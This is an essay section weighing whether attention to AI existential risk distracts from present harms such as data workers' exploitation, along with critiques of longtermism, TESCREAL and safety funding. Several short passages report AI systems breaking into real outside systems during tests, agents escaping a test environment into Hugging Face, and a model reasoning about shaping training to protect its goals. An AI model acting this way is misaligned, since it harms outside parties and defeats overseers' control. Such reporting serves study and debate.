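The EU's AI Act regulates data work as part of AI safety. Article 10 requires developers of high-risk systems to manage annotation and labelling properly, among other things. Its purpose is to make the data suitable for the system, so a developer could comply by using accurate labels from badly paid people. The Act also treats AI that allocates tasks or monitors workers' performance as high-risk, which could apply to the software a vendor uses to score annotators who work in the EU.

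Whistleblowing rules matter more for safety. A red teamer employed by a vendor may be the first to learn that a model will help with something dangerous, but usually has to sign a non-disclosure agreement. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. It appears to leave out people who test a model for an outside contractor. The EU's rules are broader. Its whistleblower directive also protects people who work for contractors and suppliers, and the AI Act applies that directive to reports of violations of the Act.

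Companies' safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle dangerous abilities in their models, can have the same gap. In the 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised staff an anonymous way to report violations and promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. As worded, neither promise covered a rater who tested Claude through an outside platform. A company could extend both promises to its vendors' workers at little cost and without changing anyone's pay or employment status.

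## Does attention to existential risk distract from present harm?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. The letter asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might one day outsmart and replace them. The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

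On 31 March, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the “AI pause” letter* that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already doing. They listed three: worker exploitation and "massive data theft", the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted the law to make companies disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products do. They also wanted a say for the people most affected, including workers who had developed PTSD while filtering the output of AI systems.

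Gebru and colleagues were right that the letter overlooked data workers. It warned that AI might destroy jobs but did not mention the jobs that AI depends on. However, the letter did address some of the other harms they said it ignored. It warned of machines flooding the media with propaganda and called for watermarks on synthetic media, which Gebru and colleagues said they supported. The letter's first reference is their own "Stochastic Parrots" paper, on the dangers of large language models. The letter and their response also both said that technology executives should not make decisions about AI alone.

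Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute objected to the letter in similar terms, saying that its focus on hypothetical, long-term risks "distracts" from the regulation and enforcement needed now. This became one of the most common objections to AI safety research.

### The claim in three steps

Critics rarely set out the distraction claim in full, but it needs something like these premises:

1. Attention, money and political time for AI's problems are limited.
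2. Attention to existential risk takes some of them away from present harms.
3. Present harms are certain and existential risk is speculative, so this shift is a mistake.

Senators have limited time and foundations have limited money, but the share they give to AI can grow. A letter warning of extinction from AI might therefore draw attention away from tax policy rather than from data workers. Whether such letters reduce attention to data workers is an empirical question. Even if they do, the shift is a mistake only if the danger of extinction is too small or too uncertain to justify it.

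Donors who stopped worrying about existential risk would not necessarily give their money to data workers, and might pay for malaria nets instead. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which challenges a leading argument that advanced AI would seek power, points out that doubts about such threats strengthen the case for spending on poverty, global health and climate change.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reconstruct the claim in more detail. They start from four effects critics attribute to talk of extinction: it increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate the policy debate, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about AI that doesn't exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether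 it would distract anyone from present harm.

They find little support for the claim. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than fear of extinction. Executives also dominated the policy debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played risks down. Telling politicians that its product might kill everyone would also be a risky way for a company to avoid regulation.

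Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, so the paper comes partly from one side of the dispute. Some of its evidence is also weak. It argues, for example, that OpenAI can't be using existential risk as a distraction because the company allegedly stopped its staff from reporting safety risks to regulators. But a company could silence its staff and still choose which dangers its executives talk about in public.

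Swoboda and colleagues accept that there are some trade-offs between addressing present harms and reducing existential risk. Someone worried about present harms might spend money on removing bias and toxic text from training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless. This work can also reduce one present harm while causing another. Sama's labellers in Nairobi read descriptions of child abuse partly to protect ChatGPT's users from such text.

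### An experiment on public concern

The best evidence on public opinion supports the safety researchers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, run between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

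Hoes and Gilardi assigned participants to four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the writing style consistent across groups, they used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be.

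The table shows how much the headlines about existential risk changed the average rating. The P-values are adjusted for the number of hypotheses tested, since a few results will look significant by chance when there are many tests. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (P below 0.01) | +0.25 (P = 0.01) |
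| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (P below 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

The headlines made people more worried about existential risk but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harm. In the first study, they increased worry about immediate harm too. All the groups considered AI more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

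One result suggests that attention to existential risk does distract from present harm. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed statistical significance (adjusted P = 0.051). It deserves some weight, because a P-value of 0.051 is almost as strong evidence as one of 0.049. But the third study, which was larger, found a small difference in the opposite direction. Its unadjusted P-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.29 points either way, so the true effect in that study probably lay between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42.

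The experiment tests a mild form of distraction, though. Participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, whereas critics worry about years of news coverage. Participants could also rate every harm highly, while legislators with limited time have to choose which harms to address. Hoes and Gilardi did ask for rankings in the first two studies, but their main results concern ratings. Among the immediate harms, people worried most about bias, misinformation and job losses. The results don't show whether anyone was thinking of data workers or had heard of them.

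*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly accepts that the finding is evidence against distraction in individuals, but says it leaves open how attention to existential risk affects funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

### Laws, searches and grants

Swoboda and colleagues take much of their evidence on institutions from an analysis published online in December 2023. Its author, who works in AI governance and acknowledged leaning towards the safety side, asked how attention to present harms had changed since existential risk became a prominent topic that spring.

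President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Members of Congress had introduced bills on deepfakes, transparency and workers' rights. At Britain's AI Safety Summit in November, by contrast, three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The author counted this as some evidence that existential risk was crowding out present harm, but thought that an international summit would naturally concentrate on global dangers.

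The analysis then used Google searches since January 2022 to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in other topics. It measured changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how much each topic's searches normally vary. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3, and those for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1. Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero.

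These estimates depend on a weak causal model. It accounted for general interest in AI, which could raise searches for everything at once, but made the unlikely assumption that nothing else affected interest in both existential risk and the other topic. A news story in which one expert warns of extinction and another calls the warning a distraction would raise searches for both, even if interest in one did not cause interest in the other. The author admitted that the model was inaccurate and the evidence weak.

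In August 2023, after the spring's warnings about extinction, the Ford Foundation gave $1.1 million over two years to DAIR, the institute that Gebru founded. Its previous grant to DAIR had been $1 million over three years, so the annual amount rose from about $330,000 to $550,000. Foundations take months to decide on grants, and the analysis ended too soon to show a slower decline, but DAIR was still receiving large grants in 2025 and 2026. Neither this analysis nor the experiment compared funding for critics of AI with spending on AI safety over many years, which would be necessary to find out whether the critics are losing funding relative to AI safety.

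Rules for platform work have also advanced since the letter, with the EU's directive in 2024 and the ILO's convention in 2026. These rules might have been stronger if politicians had spent less time on extinction risk, but labour rules stayed on the agenda through three years of warnings about it.

The best recent case that politicians were distracted is Kayser-Bril's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026). Kayser-Bril, head of journalism at AlgorithmWatch, writes that official American and European documents from 2016 and 2021 did not list the collapse of society among AI's risks. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated another open letter's warning about extinction, and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had drawn up in the United States. According to Kayser-Bril, von der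 Leyen pushed a few months later to weaken much of the EU's AI Act.

This sequence fits the theory that companies used talk of extinction to escape regulation, but it would look much the same if ChatGPT alarmed politicians and ordinary lobbying then weakened the law. Kayser-Bril also finds it suspicious that none of the executives who called for a moratorium stopped their own work. They may have been hypocritical, or each company may have been afraid to stop while its rivals continued, but either way their conduct doesn't show what influenced legislators.

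Public hearings show more directly how legislators spend their time. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. One hearing was about journalism and another about election deepfakes, so present harms got some of the time. According to Leach's list, none of the 17 witnesses at the first five hearings represented data workers or any other workers, while many came from technology companies.

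Leach agrees that the hearings sidelined present harms, but blames promises about AI more than fears of it. Executives said that AI would help to cure cancer and stop climate change, and senators repeated this with fewer qualifications. Witnesses and senators also treated AI's development as unstoppable. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, thought superhuman AI might be only a few years away, yet dismissed a pause because he didn't think it would happen. The belief that AI couldn't be stopped frustrated people who feared extinction as much as those who wanted to protect workers. Gebru and colleagues had also insisted that the race to build larger systems was "not a preordained path".

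Laws about catastrophic risk can fail data workers even if they don't distract from present harm. Swoboda and colleagues note that California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk in 2024 but signed others on deepfakes, which they take as evidence that politicians put present problems first. California passed a law on frontier AI a year later, but it seems not to protect red teamers as whistleblowers if they work for outside contractors. Legislators could have protected these workers without making the law weaker on safety, and would probably have learned more about dangerous models.

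### How speculative is the risk?

Gebru and colleagues wrote in 2023 of "imagined" digital minds with human-competitive intelligence. As late as December 2025, *Humanity in the Age of AI* argued that none of the preconditions for an AI catastrophe had appeared. The two it named were recursive self-improvement (AI that makes better AI, which then does the same) and strategic misalignment (AI that deliberately works against its makers' aims). It concluded that after sixty years without either, people should lower their estimate of the danger.

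Events in 2026 have weakened that argument. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR, an independent evaluator with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. AI that helps people build better AI is a large step towards AI that improves itself alone, although it is not there yet.

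Models have also acted against their makers' intentions. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet. The models discounted signs that the systems were real and carried on. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned and reckless, but found no attempt to hide it. Apollo Research reported something closer to strategic behaviour in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026). That model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions in training would shape later models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted, but a model with bad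 goals could reason the same way.

Calling human-competitive AI imaginary is no longer reasonable, at least in mathematics and programming. Leach's claim that AI models copy existing knowledge rather than produce any is also out of date. In December 2026 Anthropic published a proof by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces, according to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026) on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras. Whether such a system has a mind or feels anything is a separate question.

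None of this shows that AI will destroy humanity. In a well-known thought experiment by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, a machine seizes the Earth's resources to build computers so that it can prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. People used AI to prove the hypothesis in November 2026 without the catastrophe Minsky described. That is mildly reassuring, although a more independent system might behave differently.

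The labour criticism holds whether or not AI is powerful. Sama's payslips, the moderators' injuries and the unpaid hours of American raters are equally well documented whether ChatGPT understands language or only imitates it. If anything, low pay is harder to excuse when the resulting models are so useful. Critics who tie the case for data workers to the claim that powerful AI is a fantasy make that case look weaker than it is.

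The critics' view of responsibility is also partly right. Gebru and colleagues hold that the builders of AI systems are accountable for them, and people did set up the faulty security tests. Swoboda and colleagues examine a broader version of this idea, which they call the Argument from Human Frailty. On this argument, AI can threaten humanity only through human carelessness, ignorance or malice, so it is enough to correct those failings, and there is little need to study machines that escape control. They reply that if every harm from technology counts as a human failing, the claim is true but gives no guidance on what to do. Engineers who want to be careful with a model that ignores evidence need to know why it does so.

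Even a speculative risk can deserve attention. Price (2024) argues in *Big bang, low bar* that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's management had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers estimated the rate at about 1 in 100.

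Price suggests that the highest acceptable risk of human extinction might be about the same as the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, roughly 1 in 10 million. With eight billion people alive, even that risk amounts to 800 expected deaths. A critic therefore can't dismiss the danger as unlikely without being extremely confident that it is.

Taken too far, this reasoning would let anyone stop any project by imagining a large enough disaster. Price accepts that objection but says it doesn't apply to AI, because experts' estimates of the danger are far from tiny. The principle shows that existential risk deserves attention, but not how much, or that the attention should come from people who are trying to get therapy for moderators.

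### Harms that accumulate

The distraction claim depends on present harms and existential risk being separate. Kasirzadeh (2024) disputes this in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* by distinguishing two ways AI could cause a catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe is a sudden event, usually involving a superintelligent machine that escapes control. An accumulative catastrophe starts with smaller harms that gradually weaken society, until a shock it could once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

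Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it hard to agree on facts. Insecure household devices give criminals access to whole networks, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, and governments struggle to restore order because few people trust what they are told. Regional conflicts grow into wars. No single AI system causes the collapse or has it as a goal.

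The two kinds of risk need different precautions. To prevent a sudden catastrophe, Kasirzadeh proposes central control of the most advanced AI, similar to the international system for limiting nuclear weapons. To prevent one that builds up gradually, regulators in many sectors would have to share information about smaller harms and notice when these began to reinforce one another, as financial regulators try to do with risks to the banking system. On this view, people who work on misinformation or surveillance are already working on existential risk.

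The scenario is least convincing in its last step, from collapse to permanent collapse. It shows how a crisis could become very bad more clearly than it shows why nobody could ever rebuild. Past civilisations have fallen without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. But the world recovered from the pandemic, partly because those connections also spread vaccines and knowledge.

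Some experts think that familiar harms could become catastrophic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate AI risks. On average, they put the likelihood of catastrophic harm from people acting on false beliefs at 12.8%. But people who reject expert forecasts about rogue AI can't consistently rely on this forecast.

Data work doesn't appear in Kasirzadeh's scenario, but hiring more moderators for the African languages that platforms neglect, and improving their working conditions, could limit the kind of propaganda it involves. That gives safety researchers a reason to care about data workers, though a fairly remote one. It would be a mistake to make the workers' claims depend on it, because a moderator with PTSD deserves treatment even if civilisation faces no existential risk.

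### When present harms crowd out catastrophic ones

If attention is limited, present harms can also draw it away from catastrophic ones. There is some evidence of such an imbalance in American state politics. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) compared the risks discussed in a large collection of research papers with those in reports from all 18 state AI committees that had published one. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 61% of the committee reports and 70% of the research papers. AI that conflicts with human values or pursues its own goals came up in 48% of the papers but in none of the reports.

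This gap may have a cause other than concern about bias. Many of the committees wanted to know how their own governments could use AI, and a state official buying a chatbot has little reason to think about superintelligence. The committees also wrote more about benefits than about either kind of risk. Migineishvili and colleagues gave each report up to two points for how thoroughly it discussed the benefits of AI in a given area, and up to two for the risks. For government services, the 18 reports scored 30 out of 36 on benefits and 21 on risks. As in the Senate hearings, interest in AI's benefits seems to draw more attention away from each camp's concerns than the other camp does.

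*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) similarly found that journalists focus more than researchers do on tangible social harms, such as misinformation and damage to the economy or environment. This doesn't prove that such stories displace reporting on catastrophic risk. Hoes and Gilardi's main analysis tested only whether attention to existential risk reduces concern about immediate harm, not the reverse.

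Safety researchers also worry that fixing a model's visible faults can make it look safer than it is. Filters and preference training stop a chatbot from insulting people or describing abuse, but a polite model may still pursue a task recklessly when it has access to the internet. If regulators judge safety by the faults the public notices, companies may spend their effort on those faults and release models they can't reliably control. The answer is to test for both kinds of problem, since leaving the visible faults unfixed wouldn't make anyone safer.

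Some campaigners against extinction from AI have decided to talk about other issues instead. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people to see which might move them to act. Messages about jobs and children did best, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid reminders of death and find it hard to imagine a danger unlike anything in their own lives. They also note that very few people search for "AI extinction", while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025 after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots.

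They want campaigners to use everyday concerns to build support for rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks. If campaigners worried about extinction take this advice, they will draw more attention to some present harms. Data workers may not get much of that attention, because the advice favours problems that voters can imagine affecting their own families, and American parents are unlikely to see video labelling in Nairobi as a threat to their children.

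## Criticism of the philosophy and funding of AI safety

Some critics object to the origins of AI safety research as well as its priorities. They say it grew out of a philosophy that undervalues people alive today, and that a few very rich people in the technology industry fund it.

### Effective altruism and longtermism

The philosopher William MacAskill, who helped to found effective altruism, defines it as a research field and social movement that uses "evidence and careful reasoning" to find out how to do the most good with given resources, and then tries to do it. He defines longtermism as the view that improving the distant future is "a key moral priority of our time". *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) quotes both definitions. Effective altruists first concentrated on global poverty. But they compare causes by how much good a dollar does, and some came to think that preventing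 human extinction would do more good than preventing malaria.

Longtermism as MacAskill defines it is fairly modest, since most people who want to slow climate change are already thinking partly of future generations. Strong longtermism goes much further. In a 2019 passage quoted in *Eigenism* (2026), Hilary Greaves and MacAskill wrote that when evaluating an action, we can often start by ignoring its effects over the first 100 or even 1,000 years, and treat those effects as little more than tie-breakers.

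This follows from multiplying small probabilities by very large populations. Suppose that 10 trillion people will live in the future if humanity survives, and that a project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million. On average, the project saves 10 million future lives, ten times as many as a project that is certain to save a million people today. Nick Bostrom estimated that the accessible universe could support 10⁵⁸ minds running on computers. With a number that large, almost any reduction in extinction risk outweighs anything we could do for people alive now.

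*Eigenism* objects that this reasoning seems to require sacrificing the urgent needs of living people for vast, speculative populations. Many effective altruists are also reluctant to take it that far. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan writes that the movement's philosophers generally treat such results as paradoxes and try to refute them, and that its large funders support present as well as future people. Longtermism can also strengthen the case for familiar causes. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand, which would give a longtermist a reason to do far more about it.

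People can worry about AI without accepting longtermism. If there were a 1% chance that AI would kill everyone within thirty years, the expected number of deaths would be 80 million, counting only people alive today. Brennan says that people who worry about AI generally expect very powerful systems well before 2100, and that their real dispute with the critics is about facts.

Philosophy influenced the early funding of AI safety research. Alexander Berger runs Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), he says the organization took up AI safety about ten years ago because AI offered "a low probability, but a really big outcome". Donors who distrusted such bets would probably have waited to fund the research.

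### What TESCREAL stands for

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (First Monday, 2024), by Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, is the most ambitious criticism of these ideas. The acronym covers seven movements, which Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* summarises. Torres had spent ten years in these movements, working partly on AI safety.

| Letters | Movement | Central idea |
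|---|---|---|
| T | Transhumanism | People should use technology to enhance their bodies and minds |
| E | Extropianism | Intelligence and order should expand without limit, helped by free markets |
| S | Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will surpass humanity and transform the world |
| C | Cosmism | Our descendants, including digital minds, should spread through space and remake the universe |
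| R | Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better; many members consider AI a top priority |
| EA | Effective altruism | People should use evidence to do as much good as possible |
| L | Longtermism | Improving the far future is a key moral priority |

Gebru and Torres argue that these movements descend from eugenics, drive the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and help companies avoid responsibility for harm. According to *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Jaiswal's (2025) summary of the paper, Gebru and Torres relied on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about projects and money, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

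### The descent from eugenics

Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" in 1883 for improving the human stock through selective breeding. California forcibly sterilised people in the name of eugenics from 1909 to 1979. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society two years later. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky were prominent in the extropian movement of the 1990s. Bostrom went on to do much of the early work behind longtermism, and Yudkowsky founded the rationalist forum LessWrong.

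The link between eugenics and transhumanism is well documented, and transhumanism is linked to rationalism and longtermism through particular people. The link to effective altruism is weaker, because that movement began with a focus on global poverty. Forcing people to be sterilised is also morally very different from letting them choose to enhance themselves, though Gebru and Torres doubt that modern enthusiasts have abandoned the old prejudices.

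Their evidence includes 1996 messages from an extropian mailing list, in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence. They also cite a former effective altruist's account of an internal scoring system that took points away from job candidates with an average IQ. This is good evidence that some influential people held racist or elitist views, but it can't show how common such views are among people who work on AI safety now.

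*Whose Safety?* (2026), by Silva and Serena Oduro, looked for signs of this legacy in current research, using language models to classify 69,290 conference papers by their titles and abstracts. Of the 2,182 papers classified as safety, only eight mentioned race, and none named Black communities. But the models had to put each paper in a single category, and their instructions listed discrimination under ethics and catastrophic risk under safety. A paper about racist chatbots would usually have counted as ethics, so the low number partly reflects how the study sorted papers.

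Silva also points out that most AI companies' safety frameworks have no threshold for discrimination, although Nvidia's and Cohere's cover it. This is better evidence that the companies define safety narrowly, but it doesn't show that eugenics is the reason.

Even if the ideas behind AI safety could be traced all the way back to eugenics, that would not settle whether AI is dangerous. Galton also developed the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers who study data workers can use without endorsing his views on breeding. The history is a reason for safety organisations to check whether prejudice affects whom they hire and which harms they study, but it is not a reason for anyone to ignore an AI system that breaks into other people's computers.

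### Do these ideas drive the race to AGI?

Torres told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the profit motive is "only half of the picture", or perhaps less, at the leading AI companies. The evidence for this claim is strongest in how these companies began. Shane Legg, who suggested the term "artificial general intelligence", co-founded DeepMind in 2010, and its founders approached the investor Peter Thiel after a conference about the singularity. Anthropic raised $704 million within a year of its founding in 2021, including $500 million from the companies of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist later convicted of fraud.

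These ideas explain less about why the race continues. ChatGPT gained 100 million users in two months, and Microsoft's investment in OpenAI then grew to a reported $10 billion. A company can want a product like that without holding any theory about humanity's future in space. The ambition is also older than the movements. The 1955 proposal for the workshop that launched the field of AI already aimed at machines capable of "the most advanced human thought activities".

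Torres said that without these ideologies, people almost certainly wouldn't be talking about AGI now. That goes too far, but the founders' beliefs may well have started the race to build AGI sooner and helped determine which companies led it. Torres also said that many employees of these companies reject the ideas or don't know about them.

The acronym groups together people who want opposite things. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI development because he thinks it will kill everyone, while the investor Marc Andreessen says that slowing it down will cost lives. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who share assumptions about voting and free speech that a medieval peasant would find striking. Pointing out such assumptions can be useful, but Brennan thinks Torres is wrong to treat everyone who holds one of the beliefs as though they held them all.

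*The TESCREAL Bundle*, DAIR's page about the paper, quotes Torres's view that effective altruists and those who want to accelerate AI have "more or less identical" visions of the future. Even if that is true of some of them, the TESCREAL label is a poor guide to policy, because a legislator can't tell from it whether someone wants to ban the next model or release it immediately.

### Excuses for harm

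Gebru and Torres count the treatment of Sama's labellers in Nairobi among the harms of the race to AGI. This harm is well documented, but its connection to ideology is weak. Sama also employed people in Nairobi to moderate Facebook, and that work badly hurt many of them too. Outsourcing and workers' weak bargaining power could explain both cases.

The ideas might still make such harm easier to excuse. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) describes a common complaint that safety research is elitist, because members of an elite are unlikely to suffer from AI unless everyone else does first. When an interviewer asked Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute in 2023 about present dangers such as biometric surveillance, he answered that once humanity is extinct, "all these other issues cease to even matter". I can see why people who work on surveillance found this dismissive. But someone can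 think extinction would be worse without excusing surveillance, and the remark doesn't show that longtermism led any company to treat its workers worse.

Gebru's work on labour suggests a more direct connection. She told TIME that many people want to imagine a sentient machine with no humans involved, and called this part of an effort to hide what is happening. Talk of digital minds can draw attention away from the people who trained them. However, safety researchers draw attention to these people when they publish details of their human raters, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in their early papers.

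Gebru and Torres also make arguments that don't depend on eugenics. One is that engineers can't properly test a system meant to do everything, because it has no defined job to test it on. Meta advertised its Galactica model as able to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems and more. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days, when users had made the model produce authoritative-sounding nonsense. Gebru and Torres would rather see AI built for specific purposes. Safety researchers have good reason to take the argument about testing seriously, since they can't test a general model for everything it might do either.

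Torres also criticises how longtermists use the word "humanity". Some include the enhanced or digital beings that might replace us, so by their definition our species could disappear without humanity going extinct. Some also think it would be an existential catastrophe if we never created such beings. When longtermists promise to protect humanity, people should therefore ask who is included. But safety researchers who just want to prevent AI from killing people can agree with this criticism.

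### How the safety field was built

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) studied how these ideas spread. They describe AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They analysed four of its activities: forecasting, research papers, prize competitions, and online community-building through forums and career advice.

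Their opening example is an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows online debates about how to do the most good. The student then takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the same forums in the evenings. On this account, community-building and research reinforce each other because the forums help recruit researchers, whose papers give the forums more to discuss. Prizes can bring in outsiders by paying them to work on questions the community has chosen.

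In 2022 Bankman-Fried's Future Fund put large sums into effective altruist and longtermist projects. Shazeda Ahmed told Hendrix that the fund sometimes paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching, and that the professors regarded this as an ordinary grant without looking into the ideas behind it. The fund closed after his company went bankrupt, but the community kept growing.

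Ahmed also reported seeing forum posts that advised people to play down a project's connection to effective altruism. If tobacco companies should disclose the research they fund, such advice is objectionable too.

The rest of the study is less damaging than it may sound, because it can't show that safety researchers are unusually insular. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately did not examine other communities in depth, and critical AI research also has its own foundations, fellowships and institutes. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the more balanced criticism that safety researchers avoided academia's problems by working outside universities, but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

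### Who pays for safety research

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving grants, estimated in 2026 how much the main funders give. Its figures are often guesses, and it counts some money twice when one funder gives through another.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
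| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $20 million |

Together these come to about $535 million for 2025 and $1.77 billion for 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, provided about three-quarters of the 2025 total. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

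The estimate that Coefficient Giving will provide $1 billion for AI safety in 2026 is probably too high. According to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, it is on course to give away $2 billion this year, about half of it to global health charities. Giving another $1 billion to AI safety would leave nothing for animal welfare or its other causes. Still, its AI funding has grown. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its 2024 commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million.

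No comparable total seems to exist for research on data work, but individual grants suggest that it receives far less money than AI safety research. In November 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded $36.6 million to Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy. That is about 46 times what the MacArthur Foundation gave DAIR that year, and about twice the total of the Humanity AI grant round that gave DAIR $500,000 in 2026.

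Jacob Metcalf of Data & Society told Hendrix that non-profits linked to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress, more than ten times DAIR's grant from MacArthur. This difference gives the safety side much more opportunity to be heard, but it doesn't show that safety research took money from labour research.

### Financial ties to AI companies

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked Redwood and METR to investigate, and three of their researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Redwood depends on philanthropy, so it was probably freer to criticise OpenAI than a firm that needed OpenAI's fees. But safety philanthropy has ties to AI companies. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, as did Jaan Tallinn, whose money supports the Survival and Flourishing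 Fund, and the OpenAI Foundation owns a large stake in OpenAI.

These ties may soon become much closer. Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees could have about $370 billion for philanthropy if both companies went public. Spending a tenth of that each year would come to $37 billion annually, though only part would go to AI safety.

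As TNW points out, a fall in AI companies' value would then also cut the budget for checking them. The fall might even result from something a checker found. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, an essay on effective altruists' own forum, raises a similar worry about an AI company's employees becoming the main funders of the organisations meant to oversee it.

Berger says Coefficient Giving is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He argues that philanthropy can pay for this work before governments are ready to regulate, and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. A donor's investments don't make a grantee's findings false. METR, for example, publicly disclosed Anthropic's redactions when it reported on the company.

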